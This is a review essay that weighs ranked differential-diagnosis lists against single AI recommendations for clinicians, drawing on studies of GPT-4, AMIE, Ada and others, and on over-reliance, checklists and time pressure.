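A more recent set of experiments tested something like a list of two answers. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) recruited 428 people online to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI's answer, which was right for 15 of the 20. Three of the four groups also saw the judgement of another person, who agreed with the AI about 77%, 51% or 30% of the time, depending on the group.

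When the screen showed a second opinion, people followed the AI's wrong answers less often and rejected its right answers more often. Their overall accuracy did not change significantly. They took longer and became more confident in the decisions they got right. A second experiment with 516 people had similar results, even when the researchers described the second opinion as coming from another AI.

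A second opinion can reduce over-reliance more than it increases under-reliance and still leave accuracy unchanged, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. If it stops people from following wrong answers 15% of the time and makes them reject right answers 5% of the time, then over 20 reviews they gain 0.75 correct decisions from the five that the AI got wrong and lose 0.75 from the 15 that it got right. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the reduction in over-reliance would have to be nine times as large as the increase in under-reliance to keep accuracy the same. A format that makes doctors more sceptical therefore becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone as the software improves. It may still be worthwhile if following a wrong answer does much more damage than rejecting a right one, as when a man with a dissection is given a blood thinner.

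The second advisers were also not very good. An adviser who agreed with this AI only 30% of the time could have been right about at most 55% of the reviews, which is little better than chance. Doctors might gain more from a second item chosen by a good model.

A bigger reason for caution about these results is that most participants cannot have read the reviews properly. The reviews were 280 to 300 words long, and the median participant spent 176 seconds on the whole task, which is less than nine seconds per review. Participants may have been weighing two opinions about a text they had only skimmed. A radiologist who gave a scan that little attention might use a list in much the same way, but hopefully most radiologists look more carefully.

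A second opinion also differs from a second diagnosis on a list because it can agree with the first. Agreement between two advisers is evidence, and it can rightly make a person more confident. The items on a list always differ from one another and usually come from the same model, so a list that puts dissection below heart attack does not mean that anyone has independently disagreed with the software's first answer.

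Lu and colleagues' third experiment had 336 participants, and some of the groups could ask for a second opinion. This option no longer added to the time they took. People who asked at least once followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers than comparable people who never saw a second opinion, and did not reject more of its right ones. This held only when the second adviser agreed with the AI fairly often, and people who choose to ask may be more careful in other ways. The clinical equivalent would be a screen with one diagnosis and a button that shows the alternatives. This design is promising because it spares the doctor the list when she has no doubts, but it would not help a doctor who is confidently wrong.

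### From aviation to medicine

Wrong advice can leave people worse off than no advice, and this is the finding most applicable to clinicians. It held for pilots landing with ice on the aircraft and for people making simulated military decisions. Jabbour and colleagues found the same in clinicians who saw wrong scores. Doctors probably share the habits behind this effect, such as judging the computer's suggestion less strictly than the alternatives.

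The effect of the format is less certain to carry over to medicine, partly because doctors learn about their errors differently. In the space capsule, a warning light turned green after a correct repair and stayed red after a wrong one. A doctor who diagnoses a spasm of the gullet and sends the patient home may never hear that the patient was admitted to another hospital with a heart attack. Manzey and colleagues found that one failure of an aid changes people's behaviour more than a run of correct advice does. If doctors rarely find out about failures, they may trust the aid too much for years, however it presents its answers. Late or missing feedback also makes it harder for a hospital to discover that one format is causing more errors than another.

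Medical options are also harder to define. The flight-planning program let pilots draw routes only between fixed points on its map, and the capsule had nine possible faults. No software can show an emergency doctor a complete, usable list of the causes of chest pain, so she cannot be sure the right answer is on the screen. A patient may have two of the diseases on the list, or none. The doctor can also order a test instead of choosing, which most participants in these experiments could not do. A list might help her more than it helped them if it led her to the right test, but less if it led her to order several unnecessary tests.

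Expertise is the hardest difference to judge. The pilots in the flight-planning and icing experiments were professionals, but the space-capsule operators were students and the people judging film reviews were members of the public. A doctor has years of training in telling one disease from another, which should make a list easier to use and a weak suggestion easier to reject. Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram study suggests that experience reduces the influence of a wrong answer. Layton and colleagues, however, found no apparent link between flying experience and performance among their 30 airline pilots. They could easily have missed one with only ten pilots using each version of the program, and all the pilots were new to it, with about an hour and a half of practice.

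## Trials of candidate lists with clinicians

In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw five ranked diagnoses from GPT-4 followed its mistakes more often than those who saw only one diagnosis. This is the closest test so far of a list against a single answer. The result counts against the main argument for lists, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because GPT-4's advice varied in quality between formats.

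### Five diagnoses against one

In late 2025 the researchers recruited 101 radiologists in the United States, with an average of about 14 years in medicine, and gave each of them the same 20 cases, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of picking it from a menu, and had no time limit. One group had no AI, and the other three saw the formats in the table. Each group had 23 to 30 members.

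| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy from having no AI | Followed GPT-4 when it was right | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for all five | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

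The last two columns contain ranges because the figures depended on whether GPT-4's explanation was right, as well as whether its diagnosis was. When GPT-4 gave a list, clinicians counted as following it if they gave the first diagnosis on the list.

Only the step-by-step reasoning clearly helped. The list's true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 4-point loss to a 9-point gain, and the bare diagnosis's from a 2-point loss to a 12-point gain. The reasoning also outperformed the list by 9.7 points and the bare diagnosis by 7.2, although the latter difference only just reached statistical significance.

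The list group followed wrong advice more often than any other group, although supporters of lists would expect seeing the alternatives to protect those radiologists from it. They were also less likely than the reasoning group to accept GPT-4's first answer when it was right, so they did worse than that group on both commission errors and under-reliance.

When GPT-4's list included the right diagnosis, it was always first or second. GPT-4 could therefore have stopped after two diagnoses, leaving out most of each list, and included the right one just as often.

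In one case, GPT-4's list omitted the correct diagnosis, although it raised that diagnosis in other answers. A 59-year-old woman who had been blind in her right eye for several years came to an emergency department with pain and inflammation in that eye. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and many more in her liver. She had a melanoma that had started inside the eye. GPT-4 reached that diagnosis when it reasoned step by step, and its single best guess included melanoma as a possible source. Its list instead began with metastatic carcinoma (another kind of cancer that has spread), followed by lymphoma, two other conditions of the eye socket and an inflammatory disease.

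Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth. They base this on older research into how people judge diagrams of possible causes. Their experiment did not test the idea, which could explain mistakes only in the four cases where the list left out the right diagnosis, not in the three where the right diagnosis was listed second.

The radiologists rated all three formats about equally helpful. Asking clinicians which format they like may therefore be a poor way to find out which one helps them.

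### Different advice in each format

GPT-4 wrote each format separately, and its accuracy varied between them. A radiologist who always copied GPT-4's first answer would have scored 15 points higher with the reasoning than with the list. The actual gap between radiologists' scores with the two formats was 9.7 points, so the difference in GPT-4's accuracy could account for all of it.

By the same calculation, the bare diagnosis should have beaten the list by 10 points, but the difference was only 2.5. The radiologists given lists may have narrowed the gap by sometimes choosing the second item. With groups this small, the narrower gap could also be due to chance.

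The figures for following wrong advice have a similar problem. They come from seven cases for the list, five for the diagnosis alone and four for the reasoning. A radiologist who gave the same wrong answer as GPT-4 also counted as following it, even if she would have made that mistake alone. If GPT-4's extra mistakes with the list came in cases that radiologists also tend to get wrong, the list would look more misleading than it was.

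Spitzer and colleagues tried several ways of allowing for differences between the groups, and the results don't agree.

| What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|
| Adjusted for the radiologists' experience, computer skills and similar traits | The reasoning led the list by 3.9 points, which could be chance |
| Adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right | The reasoning clearly led the list, with about 2.8 times the odds of a correct diagnosis |
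| Kept only cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format | List 95.8% correct, reasoning 94.0%, one diagnosis 89.6%, no AI 77.6% |
| Adjusted for the time taken and the length of GPT-4's output and the radiologists' answers | The list group did 4.8 points worse than the group with no AI |

The list group did best in the cases where GPT-4 performed equally well in every format. The scores were so high that GPT-4 must have been right in nearly all of these cases. The results therefore suggest that a list does little harm when the advice is good, but they provide almost no evidence about what happens when it is bad.

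The adjustment for length is hard to interpret because the format largely determines how long GPT-4's output is, and the group with no AI had no output to measure. Adjusting for length therefore removes part of the effect that the experiment was meant to find. This one analysis is not enough to conclude that lists make radiologists perform worse.

A better-controlled experiment would keep the first answer the same in every format. Until someone runs it, the fairest reading is that the evidence does not show the protection that supporters of the list expect, and that the size of the list's disadvantage is uncertain.

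The percentages will not apply to current tools, because newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 and a radiologist at work has more information than a 55-word summary. Even in this experiment, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, including those given its advice. Spitzer and colleagues accept that a list may suit a more accurate model.

### When the right diagnosis is missing

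A doctor with a list can reach the right diagnosis by picking it from the list or, if the list has left it out, by thinking of it herself. Her accuracy is therefore

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

where *p* is the share of cases in which the list contains the right diagnosis, *a* is how often she is right in those cases, and *b* is how often she is right in the others. A list helps if this total is higher than her accuracy without one. Developers usually report *p*, the top-k accuracy, but the answer depends just as much on *a* and *b*, which are facts about doctors.

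Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) measured both in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*. They asked 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin to diagnose six simulated patients who were short of breath. The students watched a short video of each patient, chose from 30 tests and gave a diagnosis. Some of them had a checklist of 17 possible diagnoses in alphabetical order. For each of these students, the checklist included the right diagnosis in three cases and omitted it in the other three. The researchers warned these students that the right diagnosis might not be on the list.

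| Condition | Right diagnosis | Average confidence (10 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 49% | 59 |
| Instruction to write down and rank possible diagnoses | 53% | 65 |
| Checklist with the right diagnosis | 75% | 73 |
| Checklist without the right diagnosis | 43% | 68 |

The checklist helped a great deal when it contained the correct diagnosis. Telling students to think of alternatives, without naming any, had no clear effect. These results fit the idea that a list works mainly by reminding readers of diseases they might otherwise miss.

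The fall from 49% to 43% could easily be chance. If it was real, a checklist would still improve accuracy on average whenever it contained the right diagnosis in more than about 19% of cases, because 0.19 × 75 + 0.81 × 43 is about 49. Even if the harm was near the largest consistent with the data, the threshold would be about 40%, using the researchers' adjusted estimates, and almost any respectable diagnostic program lists the right diagnosis more often than that.

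This calculation overstates the benefit of lists. Students have more to gain from a reminder than radiologists with 14 years' experience, who will already have thought of most of the items. GPT-4's lists contained the right diagnosis 80% of the time but still gave the radiologists no clear benefit. As with prediction sets, the average does not show which diagnoses are missing.

Students given either checklist were more confident than those given none, even though a checklist that omitted the right diagnosis made them no more accurate. This is worrying because a doctor who is more confident in a wrong diagnosis may be slower to change it when the patient fails to improve.

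The students ordered about as many tests with a checklist as without one, so there is no sign that the longer list led them to test for unlikely diseases. But the tests in the simulation cost nothing, and students without a checklist already ordered 24 of the 30 available.

A list can also draw physicians towards its wrong answers. Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, had physicians name up to three diagnoses for each of 16 written cases, with or without a list from an AI. The list was wrong in half of the cases. In those cases, 56.1% of the diagnoses given by physicians with the list appeared on it, compared with 39.9% of those given by physicians without it, so the list seems to have added about 16 percentage points.

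Unlike the radiology figures, that comparison shows how often doctors would have agreed with the AI anyway. It doesn't show that they were less accurate, because a physician with three places to fill could add a wrong item from the list without dropping a correct one of her own.

The effect was larger for less experienced doctors. Across all the cases, 79.3% of interns' diagnoses matched the list when the interns could see it, compared with 52.5% when they could not. For attending physicians, who are fully trained, the figures were 63.7% and 56.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect was also much larger for doctors who said they trusted AI than for those who did not.

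### The pull of the first item

In *Accuracy and usability of a diagnostic decision support system in the diagnosis*, Knitza, Tascilar and colleagues (2021) provide a clear example of a list whose first diagnosis was wrong. They gave 102 medical students three written cases of rheumatic disease (disorders of the joints and immune system). Half of the students used Ada, an app that asks about symptoms and suggests up to five diagnoses with probabilities.

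| Actual disease | A wrong diagnosis that Ada put first | Students who saw it first and gave it as their own first diagnosis | Students without Ada who gave it as their first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granulomatosis with polyangiitis (inflamed blood vessels) | Pneumonia | 5 of 9 | None of 51 |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | Felty syndrome (a rare complication of rheumatoid arthritis) | 6 of 19 | None of 51 |
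| Lupus | Fibromyalgia | 6 of 16 | None of 51 |

Nobody in the control group made these mistakes, so the app very probably caused them. Although the students had other items to choose from, 17 of 44 took the wrong one at the top of the list. Most did not, so even students can often reject a wrong first item.

Overall, Ada made no significant difference to how often students included the right disease anywhere on their own lists. In the worst case, lupus, Ada included the disease on 51% of its lists but put it first on only 4%. Of the students with Ada, 20% put lupus first, compared with 35% of those without Ada. That difference could be chance, but it is consistent with students paying more attention to the top of Ada's list than to the rest.

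The students could not rely on Ada's probabilities to pick the right diagnosis, because in many cases the app gave wrong diagnoses a higher average probability than right ones. The results also depended heavily on what students typed in. In the blood-vessel case, the researchers had reports of what 34 students had entered, and none of them had mentioned the patient's sinus trouble, ear infections or coughing up blood.

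Research from 2003 on an older diagnostic program found that clinicians who were already considering the right diagnosis were more likely to get the program to display it prominently, presumably because they knew what to enter, so those who most needed the reminder were less likely to get it. The clinicians also held strongly to their first ideas, and changes in their diagnoses were related to whether the right one appeared among the program's top ten.

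Clinicians made similar choices in routine practice. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes 102,059 online primary care visits in which clinicians could see an AI's list. They chose a diagnosis from the list in 84.2% of visits and its first item in 60.9%. In nearly a quarter of visits, then, they chose a lower item, which suggests that many read past the first line. It is unclear from these figures whether the ranking influenced them, because a good program puts the most likely disease first, and clinicians would often have chosen that disease without help. According to the review, the clinicians' choices are not an independent measure of accuracy.

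### Early reminders for general practitioners

The best evidence for lists comes from general practice. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014), 297 general practitioners in England diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. They asked questions and requested tests through a website while a researcher on the telephone selected the answers.

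One group had no support. A second saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions. A third gave a diagnosis and then saw which other diseases their questions had not ruled out.

| Group | Right diagnosis | Odds of a right diagnosis compared with no support |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 63% | – |
| Early list | 69% | 1.31 times (plausible range 1.03 to 1.66) |
| Late list | 65% | 1.10 times (plausible range 0.88 to 1.37) |

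An improvement of six points means about one more correct diagnosis for every 17 patients, which is a useful gain from a simple list of names. The improvement held for easy and hard cases, and for experienced and new doctors. The late list had no clear effect, though the ranges overlap so much that the difference between early and late lists may not be real. Kostopoulou and colleagues think doctors become less open to suggestions once they have settled on an explanation.

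The doctor treating the man with chest pain would see an early list before she had decided that he was having a heart attack. If she saw the same list ten minutes later, she would have to give up a diagnosis she had already made.

The experiment's design favored lists. The right diagnosis was always on the early list, so the doctors never had to work with a list that omitted it, the situation in which Kämmer and colleagues' students did worst. In every case, the right diagnosis was also less common than the main competing one, such as appendicitis rather than a urinary infection, or ovarian cancer rather than irritable bowel syndrome. A reminder is most valuable in such cases. But most patients have the common disease, and a list of 17 alternatives, the average length in this experiment, could lead a doctor away from it.

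The list also stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds, and the doctors had to confirm that they had read it. A busy doctor can ignore software. Kostopoulou and colleagues cite a trial of Isabel, another diagnostic program, in which junior doctors in children's clinics looked at its advice only about 2% of the time.

The software put the diagnoses in a random order for each doctor, so there was no first item to copy. Kämmer and colleagues' checklist was alphabetical. The lists that clearly improved accuracy in these two experiments were therefore unranked, while the students who copied Ada's mistakes and the radiologists who followed GPT-4's had ranked lists. The studies differed in too many other ways to prove that ranking leads clinicians to copy mistakes, but researchers could easily test this by giving doctors the same list with and without the ranking. The result would matter to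 developers because the FDA's guidance accepts both ranked and unranked lists.

An unranked list leaves out information about likelihood. The doctor with the chest-pain patient would see a spasm of the gullet and a heart attack side by side, with no sign that the software had rated one much more likely than the other. A general practitioner starting a consultation may not need that information yet, but a doctor about to give a drug probably does.

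### Better lists and nearly the same first choice

Google's researchers built a language model called AMIE to list possible diagnoses. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), they tested it on 302 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two of the 20 clinicians in the study worked on each case. Each first wrote a list without help. One then revised their list using search engines and ordinary medical resources, while the other could also question AMIE.

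| Who produced the list | Right diagnosis first | Right diagnosis among the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Clinicians with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Clinicians with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

AMIE helped clinicians write better lists of possible diagnoses. Clinicians added the correct diagnosis to their lists in 73 cases after using AMIE, compared with 37 after using search. They dropped it in 11 cases with AMIE and 12 with search. Independent specialists also judged the lists made with AMIE more complete and more appropriate.

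But AMIE made almost no difference to the diagnosis that clinicians put first. Compared with clinicians who used search, those who used AMIE were 7.3 percentage points more likely to list the correct diagnosis in their first ten, but only 0.9 points more likely to rank it first. If these doctors had needed to act on one diagnosis, AMIE would have added very little to an internet search.

This may be because recognising that a disease is possible is easier than showing that it is more likely than the others. Clinicians could add a good suggestion to their list without dropping any of their own diagnoses, and their lists grew from about six diagnoses to eight, but ranking the suggestion first meant demoting one of their own. Xu and colleagues found that primary care physicians also often added the AI's answer without putting it first.

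A longer list is worth having if it leads to the right test. McDuff and colleagues could not measure whether it does, because the published cases already contained the findings and clinicians could not order more tests. They describe the cases as diagnostic puzzles, unlike ordinary clinical work. They also compared AMIE with search and did not compare a list with a single answer.

Older programs had similar results. Kostopoulou and colleagues cite a trial of two programs, Iliad and QMR, in which 144 internal medicine doctors listed up to six diagnoses for difficult cases. The correct diagnosis appeared on 46.4% of their lists before they used a program and 50.8% afterwards. Riches, Panagioti and colleagues (2016), in *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, reviewed 36 articles on such programs. They found small improvements when clinicians used a program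 and then revised their diagnoses, but the programs were no better than clinicians at producing the right diagnosis. They also worried that long lists full of irrelevant diseases would leave doctors less certain.

These trials mostly measured whether the doctor's own list contained the right diagnosis. That measure favors tools that produce lists, because copying all of the tool's suggestions can't lower a doctor's score unless the length of her list is limited. A fair test of how doctors choose among the suggestions should also record which diagnosis they would treat.

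### A probability for every diagnosis

The problem is simpler in skin cancer diagnosis, because the software can show every category it can assign. In *Human-computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues compared ways of showing an AI's advice to people classifying images of skin lesions. One screen showed a probability for each diagnosis, another showed only a prediction of whether the lesion was malignant, and a third showed similar images for comparison.

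*A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* describes a study with 302 participants from 41 countries, including 169 certified dermatologists, 77 dermatologists in training and 38 general practitioners. Their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77% when the AI showed them a probability for each diagnosis. Showing them a prediction of malignancy did not improve accuracy. The probabilities also worked better than showing similar images.

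The gain of 13.4 points is one of the largest for any list-like format. No screen in that comparison named a single best diagnosis, so the gain doesn't show that several answers are better than one. Participants had to choose among several kinds of lesion. The probabilities were directly relevant to that choice, whereas knowing that a lesion is probably malignant doesn't identify which cancer it is. A doctor deciding only whether to cut out a lesion might find the prediction of malignancy more useful.

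The format avoids the worst failure of a short list, which is omitting the correct diagnosis. When the software covers every possible diagnosis, the correct one is always on the screen, so *p* in the formula is 100% and the doctor's accuracy depends only on whether she picks it. But even a skin clinic will sometimes see a disease that the software was not trained to recognize.

A clinician may not pick the right answer even when it is on the screen. Tschandl and colleagues found that faulty AI could mislead clinicians at every level of experience, including experts. For example, if the software rates a lesion as 85% likely to be a harmless mole and 10% likely to be a melanoma, the 10% may reassure a doctor who ought to be suspicious.

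### What the newest trials compare

Very few studies have directly compared a list with a single answer. Spitzer and colleagues' experiment appears to be the only randomized one from 2025 or 2026 that involved clinicians. Other researchers have mostly asked whether AI helps at all.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) is typical in comparing AI with no AI. Physicians named a correct diagnosis among their first three in 75% of consultations with the AI and 65% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 12.3 points, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 22.6. This is good evidence that the tool helped them think of the right disease. The trial can't show whether they would have done better with one suggestion, because nobody received only one. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy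 in Nephrology* (2026), which had 97 participants, also compared AI with no AI.

Weakening a good single recommendation could lose much of the benefit it gives doctors. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), ear specialists and doctors in training diagnosed images taken inside the ear, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their diagnoses. In 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 mistakes and changed 46 right diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46, the AI had agreed with the doctor's original diagnosis, so following bad advice cannot explain most of the new errors.

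The doctors initially disagreed with the AI in 499 assessments and accepted its recommendation in 395 of them. Their final diagnosis was wrong in 16 of those 395 assessments, and in 71 of the 104 where they did not accept it. The professors were the most willing to overrule the AI, but they were right less than half the time when they did.

With a tool that accurate, under-reliance did more harm than commission errors. A list that made these doctors more willing to question the first answer might have prevented some of the 16 commission errors, but it would have needed to avoid adding many to the 71 errors from under-reliance.

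## Choosing from a list under time pressure

The radiologists who saw GPT-4's lists had no time limit, but an emergency doctor often has to make a time-critical decision before she can adequately check other information. The FDA regulates software for such decisions as a device whether it gives one answer or several, so a developer gains no exemption by choosing a list. The choice of format should depend on how doctors use it when they are short of time.

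### From reading the list to choosing

To use the list well, the doctor treating the man with chest pain has to read the five diagnoses and recall which findings would separate them. Unequal blood pressures suggest a dissection, a swollen leg suggests a clot that has travelled to the lungs, and pain that eases when he leans forward suggests pericarditis. She then has to look for those findings in the record or in the patient, and choose a diagnosis, or a test if the findings don't settle it.

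Recalling and checking are most of the work, and both increase with the length of the list. A list of *k* diagnoses has *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs to tell apart, so two diagnoses make one pair and five make ten. Few doctors would compare every pair, but even comparing the diagnosis they favour with each of the others takes four comparisons for a list of five, instead of one for a list of two.

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues summarise earlier research on how people cope with time pressure. People work faster, pay less attention to whatever seems least important, and ignore some information altogether. As the deadline tightens, they become less likely to rely on speed alone. The doctor might therefore read the listed answers but skip the justifications, or stop after the first answer and leave the chart unopened.

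Anchoring could also lead clinicians in a hurry to give more weight to the first answer. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) explains that people under pressure may stop adjusting away from an anchor sooner. If so, a ranked list could work as a single recommendation, and a doctor who saw "heart attack" at the top would act on it without considering the other four answers.

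The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 US clinicians use a language model on two complex cases based on real patient records. In 70% of encounters, the clinicians scanned the model's answer for a particular word or number instead of reading it through. One clinician scrolled through a ranked list of diagnoses, asked "Okay, but which one would you actually do?" and picked one without going back to the ranking.

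The study did not compare hurried clinicians with unhurried ones, so it cannot show that time pressure causes scanning. The 70% figure is also rough. The researchers ran an AI model five times to help classify the transcripts, and in nearly 30% of encounters the runs disagreed about how the clinician had read the answer. The researchers decided the final labels themselves.

The same study suggests that hurried doctors might also use a list to confirm a diagnosis they have already made. One clinician was "just looking for the part that tells me if what I'm doing is okay". A doctor who reads this way looks through the five diagnoses for her own and stops when she finds it, rather than taking the first item. A list makes this easier than a single answer does, because five diagnoses are more likely to include hers, whether or not she is right.

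Doctors can also copy the top item on a list even when they have no deadline, as many of the radiologists seem to have done. But in the online primary care visits, clinicians chose a lower item nearly a quarter of the time. A proper test would give clinicians the same ranked lists with and without a deadline, and record how often they chose the right answer when it was listed second.

### What the extra words cost

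The lengths of GPT-4's outputs in the radiology trial give a rough idea of how long a list takes to read. The table assumes a reading speed of 240 words a minute and, for someone who reads only part of the list, five items of equal length.

| What the doctor reads | Words | Reading time | Cases, out of 20, in which she sees the right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 63 | 16 seconds | 15 |
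| All five items on the list | 209 | 52 seconds | 16 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 | 47 seconds | 16 |
| First item on the list only | about 42 | 10 seconds | 13 |
| First two items on the list | about 83 | 21 seconds | 16 |

The full list takes about 36 seconds longer to read than the single answer. Over 20 cases, that adds 12 minutes of reading and puts the right diagnosis on the screen in one more case. The extra time would be well worth it if it helped the clinician catch a dissection, but hard to justify if the extra diagnosis would not change the treatment.

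A doctor who stopped after the second item would see the right diagnosis as often as one who read all five, and would spend less than two extra minutes over the 20 cases. Stopping after the first item would save about five seconds a case compared with reading the single answer, but the doctor would see the right diagnosis in two fewer cases. If hurried doctors read only the first item, they could be worse off with a list like this one than with a single answer.

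These figures are only illustrative. A difference of one case in 20 could easily be due to chance, and radiologists may skim familiar terms much faster than 240 words a minute. They may also see the right diagnosis without choosing it.

Reading the answers takes less time than checking them. Suppose that checking each rival answer against the record takes 30 seconds. A doctor who reads five answers and checks four rivals needs nearly three minutes, while one who reads two and checks one rival needs about 51 seconds. A doctor with only one minute would have eight seconds left for checking after reading the longer list, and would probably start to skip it.

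### Ten suggestions in two minutes

In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) gave 22 physicians in Japan up to two minutes to suggest up to three diagnoses for each of 16 written cases. Each case was a history that software had collected from a real patient, and half of the physicians also saw the software's ten suggested diagnoses. The finding that an AI's list drew physicians, especially interns, towards its wrong answers appears to come from the same data.

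| Measure | With the list | Without the list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in all cases | 57.4% | 56.3% |
| Correct when the list contained the right diagnosis | 84.1% | 72.7% |
| Correct when it did not | 30.7% | 38.6% |
| Median time per case | 103 seconds | 90 seconds |

All of these differences could be due to chance. The trial was large enough to detect a gain of about 15 percentage points, but a useful tool might well add less than that.

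The overall difference was small partly because the researchers deliberately used lists that omitted the right diagnosis half of the time. If the differences in the second and third rows are real, a list that contained the right diagnosis in 80% of cases would raise accuracy by about seven points. The trial therefore shows that physicians got little overall from lists that were right only half of the time, but not that lists are useless under a time limit.

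The physicians with the list took 13 seconds longer per case, which is enough time to read ten names but not to check many of them against the history. A quarter of the times in that group were 115 seconds or longer, so some physicians were probably running out of time. But all the physicians had a time limit, so it is unclear whether the list would have helped more with another minute.

Physicians made both kinds of error. When the list contained the right diagnosis, physicians left it out of 14 of their 88 answers. Harada and colleagues call these omission errors, but they are a form of under-reliance. In 26 of all 176 answers, every diagnosis the physician gave was a wrong one from the list. Interns did this in 25% of their answers and fully trained physicians in 9%.

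Entering the patient's details can take far longer than reading the results. In Knitza and colleagues' trial of the Ada app, students using the app spent 12 minutes on the first case and seven on each of the others, compared with about three minutes and two minutes for students without it. On average, the app added nearly seven minutes per case without a clear gain in accuracy.

Most of those seven minutes went to answering the chatbot's questions before it suggested anything, not to choosing from its list. A tool that took its information from the patient's record could avoid much of this, but doctors will still judge a tool by the total time it takes. Of the students who had used Ada, 61% could imagine using it in their future work, compared with 90% of those who had not tried it.

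### Whether pressure makes people follow advice

If hurried people simply relied more on whatever a computer suggested, designers could plan for it. The experiments don't agree that they do.

Boussemart and colleagues analysed how 16 people, mostly students, matched missiles to military missions. Participants could do the matching by hand or ask the computer for a plan that obeyed the basic rules but was usually not the best. Everyone had five minutes. In one version of the task, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving a minute and a half to plan again.

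The odds of using the computer were about twice as high in the version with new orders, but several participants said afterwards that they should have used it after the orders changed and had been under too much pressure to think of it. Neither overall performance nor the sequence in which people did the work clearly changed. The best result in the hurried version came from a participant who accepted the computer's plan as good enough and then improved one pairing.

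In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 images were tumour cells. Participants did this first without AI, then again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

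The researchers measured reliance by dividing how far a person moved from her first estimate by that move plus the distance left between her final estimate and the AI's. If her first estimate is 20%, the AI's is 40% and her final estimate is 30%, her reliance is 10/(10 + 10), or 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it. The effect was statistically clear but small. In this example, it would move her final estimate by about one percentage point.

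After seeing bad advice, participants switched from a right estimate to a wrong one equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 assessments each (about 7%). The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for a type of genetic test. After these switches, estimates missed the true figure by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but 19 cases in each condition are too few to be sure of the difference.

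Some of these people might have changed their answers anyway, because such estimates vary and two weeks had passed. The AI also helped on average, reducing the typical error both with and without the countdown.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a further analysis of the same experiment, found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the person's own first estimate. The countdown increased the AI's influence, but people still gave their own estimate slightly more weight. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

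Swaroop and colleagues had members of the public solve logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. Participants under time pressure saw a clock with a suggested limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, which they could exceed.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without time pressure. When the AI's advice was on the screen from the start, they followed its wrong or inferior recommendations 51% of the time without time pressure and 56% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who had worked under time pressure stayed fast after it was removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. Perhaps doctors also keep skimming for a while after a rush ends.

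The second experiment avoided this problem by keeping each of 316 people either under time pressure or free of it throughout. This time, pressure clearly increased over-reliance on advice shown at the start. But it also gave showing advice first an advantage, because people under pressure answered faster that way than when they had to give their own answer first, with no clear loss of accuracy. Asking doctors for their own opinion before showing them the list may therefore suit a clinic better than a resuscitation room.

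Other experiments conflict too. Rosbach and colleagues cite one by Rieger and Manzey in which people relied less on the computer when time was short, and one by Rice and colleagues in which they relied more. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which time pressure raised or lowered reliance depending on the task and on when the pressure began.

One possible explanation is that hurried people do whatever saves time. It is quicker to follow a usable answer that is already on the screen, but it can be quicker to ignore advice they have to ask for or work out. This fits the strike planners who forgot the computer, but not those who used it more. If so, a single recommendation should gain influence under pressure, while a long list could lead some doctors to copy the first item and others to ignore the list.

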